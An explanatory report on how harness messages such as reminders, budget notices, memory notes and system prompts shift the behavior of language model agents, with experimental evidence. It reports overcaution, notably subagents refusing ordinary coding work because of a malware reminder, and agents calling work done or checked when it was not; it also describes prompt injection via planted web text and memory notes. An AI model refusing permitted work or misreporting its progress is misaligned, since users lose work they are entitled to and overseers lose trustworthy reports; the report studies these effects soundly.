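# How non-adversarial harness messages change the behavior of language model agents

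## What does a harness tell a model, and what makes a message non-adversarial?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. To use it for tasks such as repairing software or booking a flight, developers connect it to a program called a harness, which supplies instructions, runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. The model and the harness together make an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses for programming work.

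A harness passes the user's words to the model along with other text, such as rules of conduct, tool descriptions, the time, the current folder, reminders, and token counts. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A harness message is any text the harness adds to the model's input that neither the user nor the model wrote. These messages can be much longer than the user's request. In the sample Claude Code session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, and the user's first request is 45 tokens. Those 7,850 include the user's standing instructions and the model's notes from earlier sessions, but 4,200 are Anthropic's opening instructions.

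The choice of harness can change results a great deal. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a set of 50 coding tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another (roughly one task and six tasks). They also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which the models' measured tendency to break into computer systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold when a production harness and its instructions replaced the research set-up. But harnesses differ in their tools, limits and control logic as well as in their text, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the messages. Measuring that effect requires a matched control, in which the same task is run without the message and everything else stays the same.

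### Harness and scaffold

Writers on agents disagree about what to call this software. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a report on the open-source coding agent OpenDev, uses "scaffolding" for what assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the two by function. Scaffolding is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, format), and the harness is the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A reminder that arrives halfway through a task would belong to the harness under Bui's definitions and, arguably, to the scaffolding under Hugging Face's.

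Other sources use "scaffold" and "harness" for the same thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and distinguishes both from an evaluation harness, which runs tests and grades the results. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. The best reason to use a single term comes from Gertler and colleagues, who point out that a running harness keeps rebuilding whatever the scaffold contained. OpenDev itself does this, regenerating its opening instructions and tool list when the set of available tools changes. The broad sense also suits the study of harness messages, which arrive both before and during a task. So the harness is all the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results, and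 "scaffold" is another name for it.

### The agent loop

Every harness of this kind runs a cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool list, notes about the environment and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, the model generates new tokens, and software converts those back into text.
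3. The output is either a final reply or a tool call, meaning a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. When the model produces a reply with no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a request to fix the failing tests in a file through this cycle. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests. On its fourth pass, it writes a sentence to the user and stops. Larger jobs can take dozens of tool calls.

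Step 4 affects harness messages because the harness sends the whole conversation again on every call, and the provider can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex therefore avoids editing what it has already sent. If the working folder changes mid-conversation, Bolin explains, the harness appends a new notice and leaves the old one in place. Late in a long task, the model's input may contain several such notices, and only the last one is correct. They stay there until the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing earlier parts with a summary.

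### One sequence of tokens

Programmers handle a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A rule called a chat template turns this list into one long sequence of tokens, inserting special tokens, here called role tokens, to mark where each message starts and which role it has. The model receives only this sequence and generates a reply by continuing it. OpenAI publishes code that does this conversion for its gpt-oss models. Its example takes a system message, a developer message instructing the model to talk like a pirate, and a greeting from the user, and renders all three as a single sequence ready for the assistant's reply.

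A text model receives only that sequence. It can tell where a sentence came from only by the role tokens, wording and position, and the role tokens are less specific than they look. Templates differ in how many roles they have. The usual three are system, user and assistant. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that gpt-oss adds a developer role, and Modal, a cloud computing company, also lists a separate role for tools. Providers also train models to give some roles precedence over others, which is a separate matter from who wrote the message.

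A message's role does not reliably show who wrote it. Codex describes its file and network permissions in a developer message, but it puts the current folder and the shell type in a user message, although the user typed neither. Anthropic's agent SDK returns tool results to the model as user messages. OpenDev also sends its reminders in the user role, because Bui found in early experiments that the model complied with them noticeably more often than with system messages (Bui's report gives no figures). A user message can therefore contain a person's request, a line of status information or the output of a test program.

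### A worked example

In an invented example, a coding agent's user has a failing date test and a release at 15:00. The harness first gives the model a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the session, including a rule to run the tests before finishing. It then adds a list of three tools, for reading files, editing files and running tests, followed by a timestamp, 14:10, and the user's request to fix the test before the release.

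The model calls the test tool. The harness runs it and appends the output, which shows that 41 tests passed and one failed because the program returned 3 January where the test expected 1 March. The model infers that the code has swapped day and month, and edits the file. Before calling the model again, the harness appends a confirmation of the edit, a reminder that a file has changed since the last test run, and a budget notice, which states how much of its allowance the agent has used (here, 61,000 of 200,000 tokens). The model runs the tests again, all 42 pass, and it tells the user that the fix is ready.

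| Part | Who wrote the words | Role that carries it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's developers | System | Nothing |
| Tool list | The developers of the harness and its tools | System | Nothing |
| Timestamp | The harness, from the computer's clock | User | Nothing |
| Request | The user | User | All of it |
| Tool calls and final reply | The model | Assistant | A line for each call; all of the reply |
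| Test result | The test program | Tool | A short summary |
| Reminder | The developers, as a template; the harness chose the moment | User | Nothing |
| Budget notice | The harness, from its own count | User | Nothing |

The roles are one of several plausible arrangements. The last column is based on Claude Code. In Anthropic's sample session, the user never sees the system prompt, environment details or tool names, and sees little more than a pass count from a test run. If the model in the example had stopped after the budget notice with the test still failing, the user would have seen the agent give up for no apparent reason.

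The harness called the model four times, and each call carried the same timestamp, 14:10, however long the tests took. Claude Code has a larger version of this problem with hooks, small programs that users attach to fixed points in a session and that can feed text to the model. Anthropic warns that when someone resumes a saved session, the harness replays most of the text that hooks supplied earlier instead of rerunning the hooks for past turns, so times and version numbers in that text go out of date.

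### What counts as non-adversarial

A harness message is non-adversarial if its author did not write it to mislead or hijack the model and no attacker controls what it says. Both conditions concern where the text came from, so a non-adversarial message can still be inaccurate, like a stale timestamp, or harmful. If the definition excluded harmful messages, non-adversarial messages would be harmless by definition, and there would be no need to study whether well-meant text disturbs a model's behavior.

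The definition of a non-adversarial message should not depend on the message's effect, as a badly worded safety reminder shows. A developer worried about leaked passwords might have the harness insert a line in capitals ordering the model to disregard earlier instructions and avoid anything to do with credentials. If the model then refused to fix a harmless bug in a login page, the reminder would have done damage. It also resembles an attack, but it is non-adversarial because its author meant well and controlled every word. Text phrased as system commands from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the model reads. Claude then reports the text to the user instead of treating it as background. Anthropic therefore advises people who write hooks to avoid such phrasing and state facts, such as which system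 is the deployment target.

Many agents store notes about a user's preferences between sessions, and it can be hard to say who wrote them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists user preferences among the things that memory systems preserve. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code's version consists of notes that Claude writes for itself based on the user's corrections, and the harness loads the beginning of the file at the start of every session. The words are therefore the model's, and the harness only loads them, positions them and adds any heading. If a product's software instead compiled the note from a settings form, the whole note would be a harness message. Both kinds of note are non-adversarial, even if a recorded preference for short answers later cuts a requested report down to a paragraph. But if an attacker used a web page to trick the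 model into saving the note, the note is adversarial, because the attacker controls the words even though a trusted file delivers them. Deciding who controls a message therefore requires tracing its text to its origin, not just to the last piece of software that handled it.

A tool result that quotes a stranger's web page combines text from two sources. The harness adds the label, the address, and perhaps a note that it cut the page short, and the stranger wrote the rest. Suppose the page is a forum post that advises deleting a folder and reinstalling a program. If the stranger wrote it to help another person, the text is non-adversarial, even if the model wrongly takes the advice as an order and deletes the folder. The same words would be prompt injection if the stranger had planted them for agents to obey. As Gertler and colleagues point out, the harness routes outside content into the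 model's input, where untrusted instructions can influence what the model does next.

A model therefore cannot always tell which kind of text it has received, and a definition based on intent doesn't help it tell. This is a fair objection to using the definition as a rule for models. The objection matters less for research, because experimenters who write the reminders and budget notices themselves know why they wrote them.

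### Three kinds of effect

Intended steering occurs when a harness message produces the particular action the developers wanted. For example, Bui describes an agent that declares a job complete with one item still open on its to-do list. With reminders switched on, the harness detects the open item and inserts a message naming it, and the agent goes back and finishes.

Other messages supply a fact and let the model decide how to respond. In the worked example, the time and the deadline show that the model has fifty minutes left, which is a good reason to correct the swapped day and month and leave a rewrite of the date code for another day. The timestamp changed what the agent did, which isn't a fault, because the time is useful information that a programmer would also plan around.

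The remaining kind of change is unintended, and it needs the most explanation. A tool list is a simple example. *What is a Harness?* (2026), by the harness maker Earendil, explains that a harness usually describes its tools and leaves the model to decide when to use them. Suppose the user of the coding agent asks what a leap second is, and the model replies that none of its three tools can look that up, although it could answer from its training. The developers added the list to extend what the agent could do, but here it kept the model from using what it already knew. A real case occurred in OpenDev, where some reminders fired on every cycle and the agent got stuck responding to the reminder itself, until Bui limited how often each one could appear.

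One message can have all three effects. The reminder about the changed file may get the model to run the tests, as intended, and may also give it information it had lost track of. But if the model's last edit only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, and the full set of tests takes an hour, obeying the reminder means missing the release. The developers wanted the model to obey, but not if that meant missing the release. A workable test is to ask whether the user and the developers, shown the run with the message and the run without it, would endorse the difference. By that standard, a model that reads "61,000 of 200,000 tokens used" and skips an optional rewrite has probably made good use of the notice, but a model that abandons the repair after reading it has not, because more than two thirds of its allowance is left.

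## How can a change in behavior be traced to a harness message?

Comparing one run that includes a harness message with one that doesn't cannot show that the message changed the agent's behavior. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same agent can behave differently even when nothing else has changed. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent twice on each of 50 repair tasks with each of 35 releases of its harness. In about one in eight of these pairs of identical runs, the agent fixed the bug once and failed once. A message can change how often an agent does something, and measuring that takes many runs.

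### The effect and its margin of error

The effect of a message on an action is the probability of the action with the message minus its probability without it:

effect = P(action | message) − P(action | no message)

Experimenters estimate both probabilities by counting runs. Suppose they study whether a budget notice, sent halfway through a repair, makes a coding agent more likely to stop while a test still fails. The agent does so in 40 of 100 runs with the notice and in 25 of 100 runs without it. The estimated effect is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

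Another 200 runs would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a difference between two proportions it is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.065

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives about 2 to 28 points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 experiments. The notice probably does make the agent stop early more often, but there are too few runs to show whether the effect is a minor nuisance or a serious fault. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. With 400 runs per condition and the same proportions, the interval would be about 9 to 21 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 660 runs per condition.

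The interval covers only the random variation between runs. Even if all 200 runs repair the same date bug, the notice might affect other tasks differently, so a good experiment also covers many tasks. The average across tasks can mislead too, because an average effect of zero can result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. Item-by-item counts have shown this for tool lists that the task did not need.

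### Matched controls and placebos

A matched control must use the same model version and settings, and its tools must return the same information. Tool results are hard to keep the same because a web search can return different pages an hour later, and an agent that takes a different first step will see different results from then on. Experimenters can prevent changes in the search results by saving a set of them and having the tool return that set every time. Differences that follow from the agent's own steps are often part of the effect, since a message may work by changing what the agent looks at.

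Even a perfect control can't show whether the budget notice changes behavior because of its information about the budget or because any extra text at that point interrupts the work. A placebo, which is a neutral message of the same length in the same position, can separate the two explanations. It could be a line giving the name of the project folder, for example.

Suppose the agent stops early in 33 of 100 runs with the placebo. Then 8 of the 15 points would come from adding any message at all, and 7 from the notice's content. But the intervals for both differences include zero (roughly −5 to 21 points and −6 to 20 points), so 100 runs per condition are too few to establish either effect. Choosing a placebo is also hard, because a line that seems irrelevant to the experimenter may still give the model relevant information.

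### One sentence about the user

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) applies this method to stored notes about a user. Hagar's software, TRACE, runs an agent inside an open-source harness called Pi, changes one part of the set-up at a time and records everything the model receives. For each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, the search tool returned the same ten saved articles, whatever search terms the model used. Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models, all current in October 2026, each answered every question ten times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

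In nine of the ten conditions, the harness inserted a short note just before the question, in the user role but hidden from the user. The notes came with no instructions about how to use them. The remaining condition had no note. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions, but each trial with a note used the same article order as its matching trial without one.

Notes saying that the user likes to read a particular publisher had the largest effect. They raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among the first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6 Luna, the share for right-leaning publishers rose from 8% to 58%. The Claude models already cited six or seven of the ten articles without the note, so it mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list of sources. The OpenAI models cited about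 three, and the note often brought in a publisher they would otherwise have left out.

Many users would welcome that change, but they might be less happy with the effect of another note, which recorded that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Each set of ten articles included one that spread misinformation or a conspiracy theory, and this note raised the share of answers citing that article by 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.0). The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 24% to 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 26% to 20% (well within chance), and the OpenAI models never cited these articles. Hagar counted every citation, including those a model made to criticize the article.

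The placebo was a note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. Averaged over the six models, it produced no detectable change in any outcome, and its estimated effect on misinformation was zero, with an interval of −3 to 3 points. When Hagar used the houseplant trials as the control instead of the trials with no note, the publisher effects were still 35 to 37 points and the misinformation effect was 6.3 points. So the effects depended on the content of the notes.

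Some individual models did behave differently after the houseplant note. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, cited right-leaning publishers 20 points more often. A shift that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But six models and five outcomes make 30 comparisons, so we would expect one or two such results even if the note had no effect, and Hagar reports two.

The eight-word placebo is close in length to the notes about publishers, but it is a poorer match for the note about media distrust, which has 23 words and combines distrust with a theory about the election. The experiment therefore cannot show which of these two claims led Opus 5.5 to the misinformation. A further condition with only the distrust claim would help. The fixed search results also exclude any effect a note might have on what the agent searches for.

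### Answer options that never arrived

Many comparisons change the whole harness, and developers also choose between whole harnesses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on questions about social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and tool use. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticizes a draft answer before the first copy revises it. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls (workers) answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

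Direct calls produced safe answers 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, which is within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. That result alone might suggest that dividing a task weakens a model's safety training.

The logs suggest a simpler cause for much of the loss. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up, so the workers usually answered without seeing them. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained markers for answer options, but only 8 of 423 worker inputs did. The final call included the options, but by then the model had the workers' answers to combine.

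Gringras then put the options back into every worker's input and reran 200 questions, half on bias and half on truthfulness, with five of the models. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
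| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options account for nearly all of the loss for Opus 4.6 and none of it for Llama 4. The new worker inputs also told the model to consider the options, so the repair did not fully isolate the effect of restoring them. It still shows how to trace a difference between harnesses to a particular piece of text, by reading what the model received, finding what differs, changing only that and running the task again.

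Answer options also affect scores without any harness. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On average, the share of answers free of sycophancy rose from 34% with options to 53% without them, and the scores for bias and truthfulness rose by 5 to 6 points. The change in sycophancy is well above the average effect of any of the three harnesses, although map-reduce lowered truthfulness scores by 19 points. Part of the gap between the two forms may come from the scoring, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones.

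Averages over models also hide large changes in individual models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions.

Each of the three harnesses also had its own internal instructions, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of how the calls were arranged from the effect of the text. Another of Gringras's experiments comes closer to testing text alone, because it kept the number of calls the same and varied how strongly the harness told the model to review its answer for bias. Under the strongest wording, accuracy on the bias questions fell in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). Models became more likely to answer that the matter "cannot be determined", even when the passage contained the answer.

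### Messages in combination

Even a clean test measures a message's effect only alongside whatever else the harness sent. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested this directly by running all 32 combinations of five common harness components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), with each either present or absent. Each component was a block of roughly 260 to 450 characters in the system prompt. The planning block, for example, told the model to work out what information it still needed and the most efficient way to find it.

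The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require facts from more than one article. The F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Over ten repetitions of 100 questions, the model averaged 0.233 with the tool block alone and 0.177 with all five blocks, so adding four blocks of sensible advice lowered its score by about a quarter. The newer Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly the same in both conditions (0.396 and 0.398), although that test had only one repetition. The harm from crowding in a small model is therefore weak evidence about how crowding affects current models.

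Liu also reports that some blocks lower the score in one combination and raise it in another. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. If that pattern is real, a message has no single effect. However, those four figures come from one repetition. Over ten repetitions, the combination that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170, so at least part of the reversal was probably due to chance. A model that gave each block the same effect in every combination also predicted the 32 scores better than one that allowed for interactions between pairs. The results support testing combinations more strongly than they support any particular interaction.

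Liu's placebo is less convincing. Liu replaced the blocks with meaningless padding of the same length, and scores fell from 0.198 to 0.031 with two blocks' worth of padding and from 0.177 to 0.024 with four. Liu concludes that the interference comes from the blocks' content, not their length. But the scores with padding are about as low as the model's scores without any tools, which suggests that the padding replaced the tool instructions too. Those instructions also told the model how to submit an answer, so it was bound to do badly without them. A more useful placebo would have kept the tool block and replaced only the other four with padding.

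Testing every combination of messages soon becomes impractical. A harness with ten optional messages has 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. Developers usually have to remove one message at a time from their existing harness, which measures each message's effect only in that harness.

### From a whole release to a single line

Harnesses change often, and users who notice a decline tend to blame the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues isolated the harness's effect by running one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on their own server with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness from Alibaba. They ran each of 50 tasks twice per release, for 3,500 runs in total. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend. Token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000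 in the latest ones.

Because the model never changed, the rise in token use must come from the harness, but it is much harder to find which part of the harness caused it. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the share of bugs fixed stayed at 26%. The developers had merged six sets of changes between the two versions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues identified two as likely causes. One rewrote the search tools, and the other changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Either or both could have caused the increase. The cause is even less clear for the step from 0.2.3 to 0.3.0, when token use more than doubled, because one of the changes alone added 14,550 lines of code.

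Successive releases, like rival harnesses, differ in more than their messages, so comparing them cannot show that a particular message changed the agent's behavior. Two changes can also cancel out, so a release whose score stays the same may still contain a harmful message. To find the effect of each of the two changes in version 0.1.5, someone would have to add each one to version 0.1.4 separately and rerun the tasks. If a change included both new code and new tool descriptions, the descriptions would have to be tested on their own.

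Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how the company traced part of a decline in quality to a single instruction. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes: a lower default level of reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction in the system prompt. The instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Because the three changes affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in complaints.

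Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April, after it had passed several weeks of internal tests. When the company investigated, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or a confidence interval, and some drops will occur by chance across many evaluations. A drop of the same size in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The company also attributes the damage to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same words might do less harm in another prompt. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

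### Testing what an evaluation keeps constant

Removing lines can also show whether an evaluation's own text causes part of the behavior it measures. Evaluations vary some features, such as the task or the model, and keep the rest of the prompt the same so that runs are comparable. A sentence that appears in every run may still affect the results. Suppose an evaluation tests whether agents delete files without asking, and every run includes the line "You have full access to this folder." Agents might delete files in 30% of runs with that line but only 10% without it.

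To test whether a constant line in the harness changes behavior, an experimenter can run the evaluation with the line, without it, and with a neutral line of the same length in its place, such as one stating which city the server is in. The experimenter should also check the text that the model receives. If a program searches for the line to replace it and one character doesn't match, the program may leave the prompt unchanged without reporting an error. The conditions being compared would then be identical, and the line would appear to have no effect.

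The count must also include every form of the action. If the scoring program looks only for the delete command, and agents without the message tend to overwrite files with blank ones, the measured deletion rate will be lower without the message even though users lose just as many files. The simplest way to catch this error is to have someone read a sample of runs from each condition, preferably without knowing which runs contained the message.

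## Do reminders change what an agent does?

A reminder is a harness message that repeats or adds guidance partway through a task. Developers send reminders because models tend to follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation grows. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, documentation for an agent-building library, calls this "instruction fade". Vectara's *Reminders*, from another agent platform, explains that models give the most weight to the newest text, so an instruction from turn 1 is "effectively invisible by turn 40". A reminder puts the instruction back near the end of the input, just before the model chooses its next action.

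Experiments do show that instructions lose influence, though less uniformly than Vectara suggests. They also show that a reminder can reliably change an agent's next few steps without much improving the finished work.

### Schedules and triggers

The simplest reminders run on a fixed schedule. In Pydantic's library, a reminder with an interval of 3 appears on the third, sixth and ninth calls to the model. Vectara also lets developers delay the first reminder. For crucial rules in long sessions, it suggests skipping the first 4 to 8 events (user messages or tool results) and then sending the reminder every 3 to 5 events. With a delay of 6 and an interval of 4, the reminder would appear with the user's 7th, 11th and 15th messages. The count restarts whenever the harness compacts the conversation.

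Schedules also differ in how long each reminder stays visible to the model. By default, Pydantic includes a reminder only on the call where it fires, so with an interval of five calls, the model doesn't see it on the other four. Pydantic warns that such a reminder "adds recency; it doesn't keep a rule in force". Developers can make reminders persist instead, but then copies build up in the conversation.

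Other reminders are sent only after certain events. Bui's agent OpenDev checks for unfinished to-do items, failed tool calls, tool requests that the user denied, and several file reads in a row. It sends the to-do reminder at most twice per run. A third approach uses a second model to decide whether a reminder is needed. In *Remember When It Matters*, a 2026 paper on memory for agents, a helper model reviews the work at fixed intervals and writes either a reminder or nothing.

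### How much force early instructions lose

*SEQUOR* (2026) measures rule-following over conversations of 50 turns. Accuracy fell between the first turn and the last even when the user gave a single rule at the start and never changed it. When users added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by 27% on average. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, declined much sooner. Across 240 conversations in which the rules changed, it followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% at the eighth.

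Changing rules make a task harder as well as longer, so these declines don't all come from length. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) separates the two effects. Models scored 0.778 when the whole request came in one turn, 0.734 in long dialogues where the user's wishes stayed the same, and 0.469 in equally long dialogues where they changed. Length alone accounts for about a seventh of the total loss. These scores measure task completion, however, and a model can complete a task while breaking a rule about how to do it.

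The loss may not be gradual either. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) paused 57 real coding sessions at different points and asked the model questions about itself, such as its favorite programming language. A model in a fresh conversation usually replies that it has no preferences, but after a stretch of coding work, models more often named a language. For Claude Sonnet 5, this shift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. The five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average shift, so its size is uncertain. But if early drift is common, a reminder schedule that skips the first several turns will miss it.

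A model can break a rule that it still has access to. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites Kruthof's benchmark DriftBench, in which models accurately restate rules while breaking them. In *StateWise*, Llama followed its rules less often when a system prompt asked it to write them out before each answer, and its list matched the real one only 0.3% of the time. A reminder that contains the rule avoids this problem, at least for small models.

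### Reminders tested against a control

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested reminders on a very simple task, in which a model had to keep a counter correct over 200 steps. The model made at least one error in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, and in none of 20 when a reminder gave the correct value at every step. A single reminder straight after the first error was much less effective. Of 15 runs that went wrong, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. In 5 of the 15, the model continued counting from its own wrong number. These reminders supplied the right answer, which a harness on a real task often doesn't have.

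Repetition also helped partly in conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so little of the character remained by the end.

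A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the later decline by 22% when sent on a fixed schedule and by 27% when triggered by drift. Repeating the whole character description slowed it by 35% and 38%, respectively. The differences between fixed and triggered timing could be due to chance. The model saw each reminder for only one reply, and the benefit seems to have been short-lived. Under the fixed schedule, scores fell by an average of 0.6 points across stretches with a short reminder and 4.8 points across stretches without one, though the 4.8 includes the steep fall at the start.

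Changing what the reminder said helped much more. In one condition, a monitoring model compared the student's recent behavior with the target and wrote a correction, which slowed the decline by 87%. Part of that gain may be specific to the ratings that Leins and colleagues used as their outcome, because the monitor worked from the same ratings. The comparison still suggests that telling a model what it is getting wrong is more useful than repeating what it should be doing.

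The results for coding agents are less encouraging. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested messages asking an agent to check its work. It used seven recent models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench and about 30 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench Verified, with three trials per task. Without these messages, the models solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows how much the messages changed these rates on average, in percentage points.

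| Message | Role | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | System | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Instruction at the start | User | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Reminder a few turns after an edit | System | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| Reminder right after an edit | System | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Reminder right after an edit | User | +5.4 | −0.3 |

Reminders in the system role did no better than an instruction at the start, which doesn't fit the theory that late messages have an advantage. Each average rests on roughly 600 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be 5 to 6 points either way. Using the same tasks in every condition narrows it somewhat, but the differences between rows could easily be noise. Individual models' results also varied a lot. Qwen3.8-Max gained 12 to 13 points from the three reminders on Terminal-Bench and none on SWE-bench.

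The agents responded to the reminders. Ordinarily, they ran a recognized check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, they ran some command within two turns of 90% to 97% of the user-role reminders. But a check helps only if it covers the error. After one reminder, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but missed the invalid word substitutions it had made. As in the student conversations, specific information helped more. When a separate model inspected the work and reported defects, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench and by 4 to 7 on SWE-bench.

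*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) found no benefit from reminding a small Gemma 4 agent of its latest finding after compaction. The agent solved 47 of 98 coding tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. The 95% interval rules out gains above about 6 percentage points and harms above about 8, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The harness had a finding to insert at only about half to two thirds of compactions, which would dilute any effect.

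Reminders look more effective when researchers count the mistakes agents make along the way. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 200 coding tasks with and without reminders tied to what had just happened. With reminders, the model made fewer errors of all four kinds they tracked, but they ran each version only once per task and had no placebo. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports an even sharper change in behavior, though only in a handful of runs. One agent had relevant notes in storage and standing instructions to use them, but didn't look at them once in 114 turns. When the harness inserted the notes, agents began using them within seconds. But all 12 graded runs passed their tests, with or without the inserted notes.

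The largest gains for a reminder about rules come from a single-prompt test on older models. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a writing task with a formatting rule, then added other work. With five arithmetic problems added, the models followed the rule 67% to 72% of the time. When the prompt put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder, they followed it 93% to 100% of the time. But that version also left out the original writing task, which gave the models less to do, so the whole gain can't be credited to the reminder.

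### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In 2026, Claude Code attached a reminder to the result of every file read, with instructions to consider whether the code was malware and then to refuse to improve the code. In issue 49363 on Claude Code's public GitHub page, a user reported that three of five subagents (separate agents that the main agent gives parts of a job to) had refused ordinary work on an open-source project. All five ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

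The reminder lacked the words "if it is malware", so it raised the question of whether the file was malicious and then gave an order that didn't depend on the answer. Most human readers would supply the condition themselves, since there is little point in asking the question if the order is the same either way, and it would be strange for a coding tool to forbid all coding. A reader who takes each sentence literally has to refuse even when the file is plainly harmless.

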